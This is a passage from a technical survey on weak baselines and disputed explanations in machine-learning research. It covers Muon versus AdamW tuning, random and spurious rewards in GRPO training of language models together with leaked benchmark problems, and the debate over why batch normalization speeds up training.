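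*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a version of Muon that weakens its weight decay as the learning rate falls. Ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much computation to reach the same loss when the two versions shared settings, but only 1.03 times as much when both were tuned. The shared settings had made weight decay far too strong for both versions, and this hurt the new version less because it applied only 73% as much decay over a run. After tuning, a small advantage remained on all four seeds, and it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the models became larger. But these models were tiny, with at most 15 million weights in use at a time, and the results for the larger sizes come from single seeds.

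A ranking can also depend on when someone measures the loss. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the loss then falls quickly. A likely reason is that large steps keep overshooting, which hides some of the progress until the steps shrink. A method that gains more from this phase can have a higher loss for most of the run and still finish with a lower one. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

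In their follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of using weight decay. Hyperball started slightly behind weight decay and overtook it as the learning rate fell, so anyone comparing the two halfway through training would have rejected the better method.

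Even the end of pretraining may be too early to judge a model that will be fine-tuned. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of pretraining data can change whether Muon or AdamW performs better after fine-tuning.

### Disagreement among careful studies

Studies that tune optimizers extensively still rank them differently. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million weights. At the largest size, AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the updates, clearly performed best. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Muon beat MARS.

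Semenov and colleagues also showed that tuning can easily change the baseline's rank. When they decayed the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10% and used stronger weight decay, AdamW beat SOAP in a setting similar to one where SOAP's inventors had reported that SOAP beat AdamW.

Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over Muon to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs processed at most about 0.1 million tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues' runs processed at least 0.4 million. Small batches are noisier, so methods that reduce noise help more with them. Semenov and colleagues may also have stopped their learning rate search too early for Muon. In one of their sweeps, Muon with weight decay did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates to be between 0.004 and 0.008 on somewhat larger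 models.

A similar objection applies to Wen's own result at 1.2 billion weights. Wen and colleagues took the settings at that size from the fitted formula, which they checked with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, the two optimizers were not tuned equally at the size where Muon's lead shrank.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that poor scaling of hyperparameters is the likely reason for such conflicting results. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million weights, then used mathematical rules to adjust the settings for wider models. Muon's speed-up stayed at about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion weights. When they instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works well for AdamW, the speed-up at the largest size fell below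 1.1. As a check, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on the larger models and found no improvement.

Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Qiu estimates that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation.

The 2026 follow-up by Wen and colleagues partly reconciles the two groups' results. Ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion weights, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%. Both groups now have evidence that whether Muon's lead shrinks depends on how people control the size of the weights as models grow.

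### The value of easy tuning

Equal tuning can hide how much tuning each method needs. If researchers search until nothing improves, a method that needs five trials gets no credit over one that needs 500, though the difference matters to anyone who can run only five. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, recommends comparable tuning budgets and lists nine kinds of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune. A fuller comparison would report each method's best score after one, ten and a hundred trials.

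By this standard, the evidence on Muon is mixed. In Wen's 2025 study, four of AdamW's hyperparameters needed retuning as models or datasets grew, compared with only the learning rate for Muon. Qiu and colleagues call Muon the easiest to tune of the optimizers they tested. But *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that picking one configuration at random from a prepared pool loses an expected 13.66% of performance for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. These findings are compatible because Muon can have fewer settings to adjust and still lose more performance when one is set badly. In the fine-tuning study, its results worsened sharply above its best learning rate.

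Muon won every main comparison in that benchmark when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. When both had the same training time, AdamW won on language, because Muon's extra calculations took over half of its training time. However, the models were small and the code was a reference version, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the overhead below 10%.

Large models provide evidence that some of the gain is real. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a 2026 study at NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues compared the optimizers on models of up to 72 billion weights. On a 30-billion-weight model, with the same batch size for both optimizers, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and a higher average score in mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), and their coding scores were level. The researchers did not tune Muon's learning rate separately but rescaled its updates to match the size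 of AdamW's. If AdamW's learning rate was good, this is more likely to have handicapped Muon than helped it.

At 72 billion weights, Muon scored 4.5 points higher than AdamW in coding and 3.3 points lower in mathematics. But the Muon run used twice AdamW's batch size and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually at the start, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the optimizer. Muon's tolerance of very large batches is still useful, because it lets developers spread training over more chips.

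DeepSeek also uses Muon for most parts of its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability, and describes rescaling Muon's updates so that the company could reuse its AdamW hyperparameters. This adoption suggests that Muon works well on models too large for hundreds of trials, but it does not show how much Muon improves on an equally tuned AdamW. Developers of such models also need settings that carry over from small models. Hyperball may help, since its best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across the widths and depths that Wen and colleagues tested, compared with two to four for ordinary weight decay.

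## Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: weak baselines and random rewards

Researchers now use algorithms derived from PPO to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. The baseline is usually the same model before this extra training. Its score depends on the wording of the prompt, the length limit on answers and the way a program extracts the final answer, so a researcher can understate the baseline through poor measurement alone. Several published gains shrank or vanished once other researchers measured the starting model properly. One group also obtained large gains by rewarding a model at random.

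### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy is a language model and each action is its choice of the next token. The model writes a full solution to a problem, and a program compares the final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a version of PPO without the value network. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and response i, with reward Rᵢ, gets this advantage:

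Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The rest of the objective consists of PPO's clipped term, with the probability ratio r computed for each token, and a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before training.

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

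Since 2025, researchers have proposed changes to nearly every part of this recipe, each with its own reason:

- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.
- REINFORCE++ normalizes over a whole batch of problems, on the grounds that competition among responses to a single problem can teach the model to exploit the reward.
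- DAPO gives each token equal weight, where GRPO gives each response equal weight. It also raises the upper clipping limit to encourage exploration, and samples further when a group is all correct or all wrong, so that every group provides a signal.
- GSPO computes r for whole responses. CISPO caps the weight that r gives a token, but never drops a token from the update as PPO's clip does.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that much of this advice is contradictory. They think this is probably because the teams used different settings, training data and starting models.

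### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and changed only the reward between runs. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
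| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The same, but only on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | About half of all responses, picked by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. But on other model families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, wrong and random rewards nearly always left scores flat or lowered them. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single example. Both also consistently helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for the others.

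Shao and colleagues propose that training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use a helpful strategy from pretraining more often, instead of teaching it anything new. Before this training, 65% of the model's solutions contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

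Shao and colleagues tested this by encouraging the habit and then discouraging it. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. They also repeated the training but withheld the reward from any response that contained "python". The format reward then stopped helping, as expected. The wrong-answer reward, however, raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the training also encourages other useful habits, such as repeating less.

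Random rewards can favor some habits because GRPO clips its updates. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random advantages average out to zero, but clipping makes their effects uneven. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens and ε = 0.2. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping blocks further increases above 0.6 and further decreases below 0.4, so on average the probability moves back toward 0.5. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can fall below the lower limit but can't exceed the upper one, so clipping can only correct it upward. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

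When Shao and colleagues turned the clip off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start. *Spurious Rewards* originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but its 2026 revision proposes the clip as the explanation. The clip can explain why random rewards strengthen a habit, but not why that habit raises the score.

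### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the higher scores to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. They think random rewards lead the model to retrieve answers it has already memorized.

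To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen, and trained on 700 of each length. Correct rewards improved Qwen's results steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but leakage isn't the only difference between the new test and MATH-500. The new problems are bare calculations, where writing code that the model cannot run may not help much, and the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one instead of being 0 or 1.

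Shao and colleagues also tested their models on two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, which allows a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, every reward other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen was given the first 60% of each problem and could complete 20% of the 2024 problems but none from 2025. These results favor leakage, although 10 points on AIME is only three problems.

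The two explanations may overlap. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done if it had memorized only the answers. But when they reworded the story around a problem, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorized methods along with the wording that triggers them.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and argues that these layers retrieve memorized answers. But it treats any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how widely the model spreads its choices. Its training problems came from outside the listed sources of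 Qwen's data, but that does not rule out leaks in the test problems.

### Random rewards as a control

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows how to test whether a reward caused a gain. Suppose a researcher proposes the format reward and correctly reports a gain of 13.8 points on MATH-500. The benchmark cannot test the obvious explanation, that the model learned from being rewarded for good format, because the score would rise by the same amount if the benefit came from the clip or from any training at all on this model.

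A run with random rewards keeps the problems, code and number of steps the same, and removes only the information in the reward. That run gained 21.4 points, more than the run that rewarded format, so the format run's gain is no evidence that rewarding format is useful.

Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is evidence that correctness matters. But the difference doesn't cleanly measure how much it matters, because the two kinds of training seem to work differently. With correct rewards, the share of solutions with code rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. When a model gains nothing from random rewards, its whole gain from correct ones is easier to credit to the reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including baselines like random rewards as "diagnostic controls" and testing on several model families.

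### Understated starting scores

Random rewards do not control for a poorly measured baseline, because every reward in the table above has the same starting score. In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers gave the starting model a score well below its official score or its score in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which measured many models in a uniform way. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's properly measured score.

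Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, 15 points above the starting score that Shao and colleagues used in *Spurious Rewards*. Against the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5, and the format reward lowers the score by about a point. These figures may understate the gains, because the trained models might also score higher under better test settings.

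Prompts alone can produce gains of this size. Shao and colleagues found that an irrelevant prompt of placeholder text raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks a text as a conversation. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from adapting to that template. If so, a better prompt would have produced much the same gain as hundreds of training steps.

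Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons are not fully fair, because Alibaba's official scores come from prompts with worked examples and some of the papers used prompts without them. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Their critique is not independent of *A Sober Look*, since Prabhu worked on both.

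### Noise in the test itself

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds, which fix the random choices a model makes while answering, not while training. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the model on different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe differences between testing programs as generally one or two points, but one of the two models they compared scored 22.2 with one program and 17.7 with the other.

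They then retested published models, using ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500. In the selected results below, the first row of each group shows the starting model, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
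| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. LIMR and Oat-Zero clearly improved on their starting model on MATH-500, though less than Alibaba's own instruction tuning did. They gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but essentially nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, but leaked problems from 2024 would produce the same pattern.

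The standard deviations cover only the randomness in answering. Each row describes a single trained model, so the table can't show whether repeating the training with a new seed would give the same result.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small test sets and choosing the temperature and top_p separately for each model. The second recommendation applies the principle of tuning all models equally to testing as well as training.

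### Testing GRPO's parts separately

Liu and colleagues tested whether the parts of GRPO and its variants do what their inventors claimed. They rebuilt the common techniques in one program and tested them on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, using easy, medium and hard training problems. Most techniques helped only under some conditions. Training on easy problems was more stable without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Nearly all responses to an easy problem get the same reward, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it inflates the update. This result supports the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO, at least for easy data. Weighting tokens equally helped base models but did little for models that had already been trained further.

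They then added just two techniques to the plain PPO objective, weighting tokens equally and normalizing with the group mean and the batch standard deviation. This recipe, Lite PPO, beat GRPO and DAPO. But every model in the study came from the Qwen family, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3 too, so the ranking needs confirmation on another family.

In a separate comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) trained the same model with each method on a number puzzle. DAPO did best with its extra sampling for all-correct and all-wrong groups switched off.

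*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of GRPO from the training of three small models, two Qwen and one Llama, and found that two of the parts mattered. Full GRPO raised the smallest model's score on grade-school problems from 41.5% to 50.9%. When the model learned only from responses with a positive advantage, its score fell to 35.6%, below where it started. Replacing the group-relative advantage with the raw reward gave 44.7%.

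The clip seemed unnecessary, since the simplified method, which drops both the clip and the ratio r, beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of the stronger performance that Carrino and colleagues consider possible. The lead comes entirely from the Qwen models, as each method won four comparisons on Llama. The results support dropping the clip for simplicity in small runs like these, but they don't show that dropping it improves reasoning.

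### Higher ceilings and faster training

A short run can mislead in another way, because some changes only make training faster while others raise the level it eventually reaches. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on separating the two. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves after an amount of computation C:

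R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, two recipes start at 0.30 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches half its gain after 3,000. The first recipe leads 0.41 to 0.38 after 1,000 hours, but the second leads 0.56 to 0.51 after 16,000, so a researcher who stopped at 1,000 hours would have kept the recipe with the lower ceiling.

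Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a model with 8 billion weights, using about 4,000 GPU-hours for each test. They combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed or replaced each part in turn in leave-one-out runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first half of each run and compared its prediction with the second half. A final run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the curve fitted to its first 50,000.

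One of the largest effects came from numerical precision. The program that generates the responses and the program that updates the weights use different low-level code, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts r. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The three ways of normalizing advantages used in GRPO, REINFORCE++ and Dr. GRPO gave similar results. As with PPO's code details, a choice that researchers rarely discuss in papers mattered more than one they had debated. The order of training problems and penalties for long answers also mainly affected speed.

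The choice of objective did affect the ceiling, which was much higher with GSPO and CISPO than with DAPO. Carrino and colleagues, by contrast, found the clip and the ratio unnecessary. A likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues let the weights get up to eight updates ahead of the model that writes the responses. The ratio r can then stray further from 1, so it matters more how the objective handles it.

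This kind of evidence takes a lot of compute. ScaleRL has eight main parts, so one leave-one-out run for each takes 128,000 GPU-hours, and a factorial comparison of all eight would take about 4 million. Fitting a curve reduces the compute needed by predicting the end of a run from its beginning. But the fits generally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the data there are too erratic, so on a model of this size, an ablation shorter than that could not reliably distinguish a higher performance ceiling from faster training.

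## Batch normalization: a standard explanation that later experiments contradicted

The earlier cases were about how large a gain was or which part of a recipe produced it. Both questions have fairly clear answers for batch normalization, a layer that two Google researchers introduced in 2015. Adding the layer makes many networks train much faster, but the reason is disputed. In 2018, a group at MIT tested the inventors' explanation, and the results contradicted it.

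### How the layer works

A unit in a network computes one number per example, so a batch of m examples gives m values. Batch normalization takes the mean μ and variance σ² of those values and replaces each value x with y:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ × x̂ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore the original mean and spread if that lowers the loss. After training, the layer uses fixed values of μ and σ², so the output for one example no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

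If a unit's values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 12, 14, 16 and 18 give the same result, and so do 20, 40, 60 and 80. If earlier layers change in a way that only shifts or stretches a unit's values, the normalized values passed to the rest of the network stay the same.

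### A measured speed-up and an inferred reason

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added the layer to Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, six other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
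| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by more than half. The abstract's figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row, which also includes weaker regularization, more thorough shuffling of the data and other changes. The higher learning rate depends on batch normalization, because the original network's weights overflowed at five times its usual rate. But the shuffling added about 1% to accuracy and might have helped the original network too.

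Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. As training changes the weights of earlier layers, the distribution of values reaching a later layer also changes, and the later layer has to keep readjusting. They argued that a layer and everything after it can be treated as a separate network. Networks train better when the distribution of their inputs stays the same, so holding each layer's inputs steady ought to help. They also worried that a shift could push the inputs of a sigmoid function far from zero, where the function is nearly flat and gradients almost vanish.

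Their direct evidence for this reason was weak. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, and tracked the inputs of one typical unit in the last hidden layer. With batch normalization, those inputs drifted much less and the network learned faster. Both could be separate effects of adding the layer, so the experiment does not show that the steadier inputs caused the faster learning. The steadier inputs were also to be expected, since the layer resets the mean and variance at every step. The main result came from Inception, which used a different function, max(x, 0), that does not flatten for large positive inputs, so the argument about sigmoids applies less to it.

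The paper also lists other effects. For example, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change the normalized output, and larger weights receive smaller gradients, which limits their growth. Ioffe and Szegedy left the precise effect on gradients to further study. But they put internal covariate shift in the paper's full title, and other researchers adopted that explanation.

Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the explanation's key terms were too vague for anyone to tell whether it was true. Ioffe and Szegedy had written about changes in a distribution without specifying how to measure them. They had also altered the meaning of "covariate shift", an established statistical term for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and correct answers unchanged. By 2018, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalization paper first.

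*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) similarly argues that batch normalization's success can be explained without internal covariate shift, and that such a vague idea is hard to falsify. It does not deny that the shift exists. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) had earlier credited Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offered a new method to remove it.

### Adding the shift back

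Since nobody had defined the shift precisely, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested two versions of it. They mostly used VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Batch normalization raised the network's test accuracy from 80% to 83% and made training much faster. But when they plotted individual layers' inputs during training, those of the normalized network looked only slightly steadier.

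They then deliberately made the inputs unsteady by multiplying every value by a random factor and adding a random offset after each batch normalization layer. At every training step, they drew a new average factor between 1 and 1.25 and a new average offset between −0.5 and 0.5 for each unit. These changes were substantial, because normalized values typically lie between −2 and 2. This made the layers' inputs less steady than those in a network without normalization.

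The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one. If steady inputs had caused the speed-up, the noise should have removed most of it.

The experiment does not support Ioffe and Szegedy's claim that ordinary training produces enough shift to slow a network down. A defender of their explanation could reasonably reply that shifting inputs can do harm, since the same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training entirely. The noisy network with batch normalization may still train because each batch normalization layer removes much of the shift passed on by the layer before it. Batch normalization would then protect against large shifts, which is different from what Ioffe and Szegedy claimed.

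Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to what training actually does. At each step, training computes gradients for all layers at once and then updates them together. By the time a layer takes its step, the layers before it have changed, so its gradient may be out of date. Let G be the gradient for one layer's weights before the update, and let G′ be the gradient for the same weights after only the earlier layers have moved. The shift is then:

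internal covariate shift = ‖G − G′‖

A large value means the layer was adjusting to a situation that no longer exists. The researchers also compared the directions of G and G′. By both measures, normalized networks had about as much shift as unnormalized ones, and often more. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer linear network trained on all its data at every step. G and G′ were almost identical throughout training when this network had no batch normalization. Adding it made them almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

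The gradient measure differs from Ioffe and Szegedy's definition, so it could not refute them on its own. But the two experiments together cover the obvious readings of their idea. Batch normalization still helped when layer inputs were unstable, and it did not keep a layer's gradients from going out of date as earlier layers were updated.

### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. The gradient gives the slope of this surface only at the current point. If the surface is rough, the slope may be quite different a short distance away, so a large step can increase the loss. Smoothing makes the slope change more gradually, so the gradient remains a good guide over larger steps and training can use a higher learning rate.

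They paused training at many points, moved different distances along the gradient and measured how the loss and gradient changed. Without batch normalization, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much as it did with batch normalization.

They supported this with a theorem about a single unit. Let g be the list of m gradients showing how the loss responds to each of the unit's m values in a batch. If g_BN is the same list after someone inserts batch normalization, then:

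‖g_BN‖² ≤ (γ² / σ²) × ( ‖g‖² − (sum of g)² / m − (x̂ · g)² / m )

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all m values together or stretch them. Batch normalization cancels both kinds of change, as in the example with 2, 4, 6 and 8, so neither affects the loss. Subtracting these terms makes the gradient smaller, unless the factor γ²/σ² makes it larger again. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore restates the result as holding in certain situations, such as when γ is smaller than σ. A second theorem gives a similar result for curvature, under further assumptions.

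These theorems cover one added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β held constant. They mostly concern the unit's values, but training adjusts the weights. Santurkar and colleagues prove only a worst-case bound for the weights.

In their last experiment, they replaced the standard deviation in the formula with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. Networks trained about as well with these alternatives as with batch normalization, and one alternative did better in the 25-layer linear network. The alternatives also smoothed the loss surface to a similar degree. But they made the distributions of layer inputs shift more than in an unnormalized network, which is further evidence against the original explanation.

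### Objections to the smoothness account

The evidence that smoothness explains the faster training has the same gap as the 2015 handwritten-digit experiment. Batch normalization makes the surface smoother and speeds up training, but no experiment in the study removed the smoothness while keeping the normalization. The alternative formulas do not isolate smoothness either, because they share other properties with batch normalization. For example, doubling the weights does not change the output of any of them.

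Santurkar and colleagues also left out residual networks, which add each block's input to its output and are much more common than VGG. They explained that residual connections seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization and would confuse the comparison. *PyHessian* (2019) partly fills this gap, reporting that removing batch normalization from residual networks with 32 and 38 layers made the loss surface sharper, as the smoothness account predicts.

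*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) provides the strongest evidence against the smoothness account. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable once the curvature of the loss surface exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. When every step used all the training data, the curvature along the path rose to about 2/η and stayed there, with or without batch normalization. The study found no evidence that the layer made the path smoother. This result is limited to full-data training and the architecture tested, whereas Santurkar's VGG networks were trained on batches of 128 images. The smoothness account may therefore hold for small batches, but it doesn't hold in general.

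Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, objected on theoretical grounds that smoothing can at best reduce the number of steps by a constant factor. It can't change how quickly that number grows as the required precision increases. They added that Santurkar's analysis considers the curvature in only one direction at each point.

### Separating length from direction

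Kohler and colleagues offered an account of their own. A unit's weights form a vector, which has a length and a direction. Batch normalization ignores the length of the original vector w and lets γ set the length instead. If S is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the unit behaves as though its weights were:

γ × w / √(wᵀSw)

Training can then search for a good direction and a good length separately. Kohler and colleagues proved that this helps in a simple case, where a single unit sorts normally distributed inputs into two classes. All the points where training could settle then lie on one line, so the best direction is the same whatever the loss function. Making the final gradient ten times smaller multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 100 for ordinary gradient descent, but increases it only slightly for their method.

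A single unit has no earlier layers, so no speed-up there can come from reducing internal covariate shift. However, the proof covers a modified method that finds the best length at every step and keeps adjusting the learning rate. When Kohler and colleagues tested plain batch normalization on the same kind of problem, it did about as well as ordinary gradient descent. They concluded that separating length from direction does not alone capture the method's full potential. In a network with six hidden layers, they found that batch normalization made the middle layer's gradients depend less on the layers after it. They acknowledged that they could not separate this from batch normalization's other effects.

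Another account applies only to residual networks. According to *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), batch normalization gives most blocks little influence at the start of training, so a deep network initially behaves like a shallow one. This explanation's advantage over the others is that engineers can produce the same effect without normalization by choosing suitable starting weights or adding a scalar to each block.

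### Later versions of covariate shift

The covariate shift explanation has persisted. *Controlling Covariate Shift using Balanced Normalization of Weights* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) presented a method that normalizes weights and trains about as fast as batch normalization on standard image tests. That result supports the method, but it is no better evidence for the covariate shift explanation than batch normalization's own speed was.

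*Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) defines the shift more precisely as later layers learning from stale information within one training step. This is close to the difference between G and G′. The staleness may be a real problem, but batch normalization did not reduce it when Santurkar and colleagues measured this version of the shift.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes a related effect that is easier to measure. Some activation functions produce mostly positive outputs, which makes weights drift in the negative direction. Subtracting the mean suppresses this drift. The paper treats this as a side benefit of normalization and does not claim it explains the faster training.

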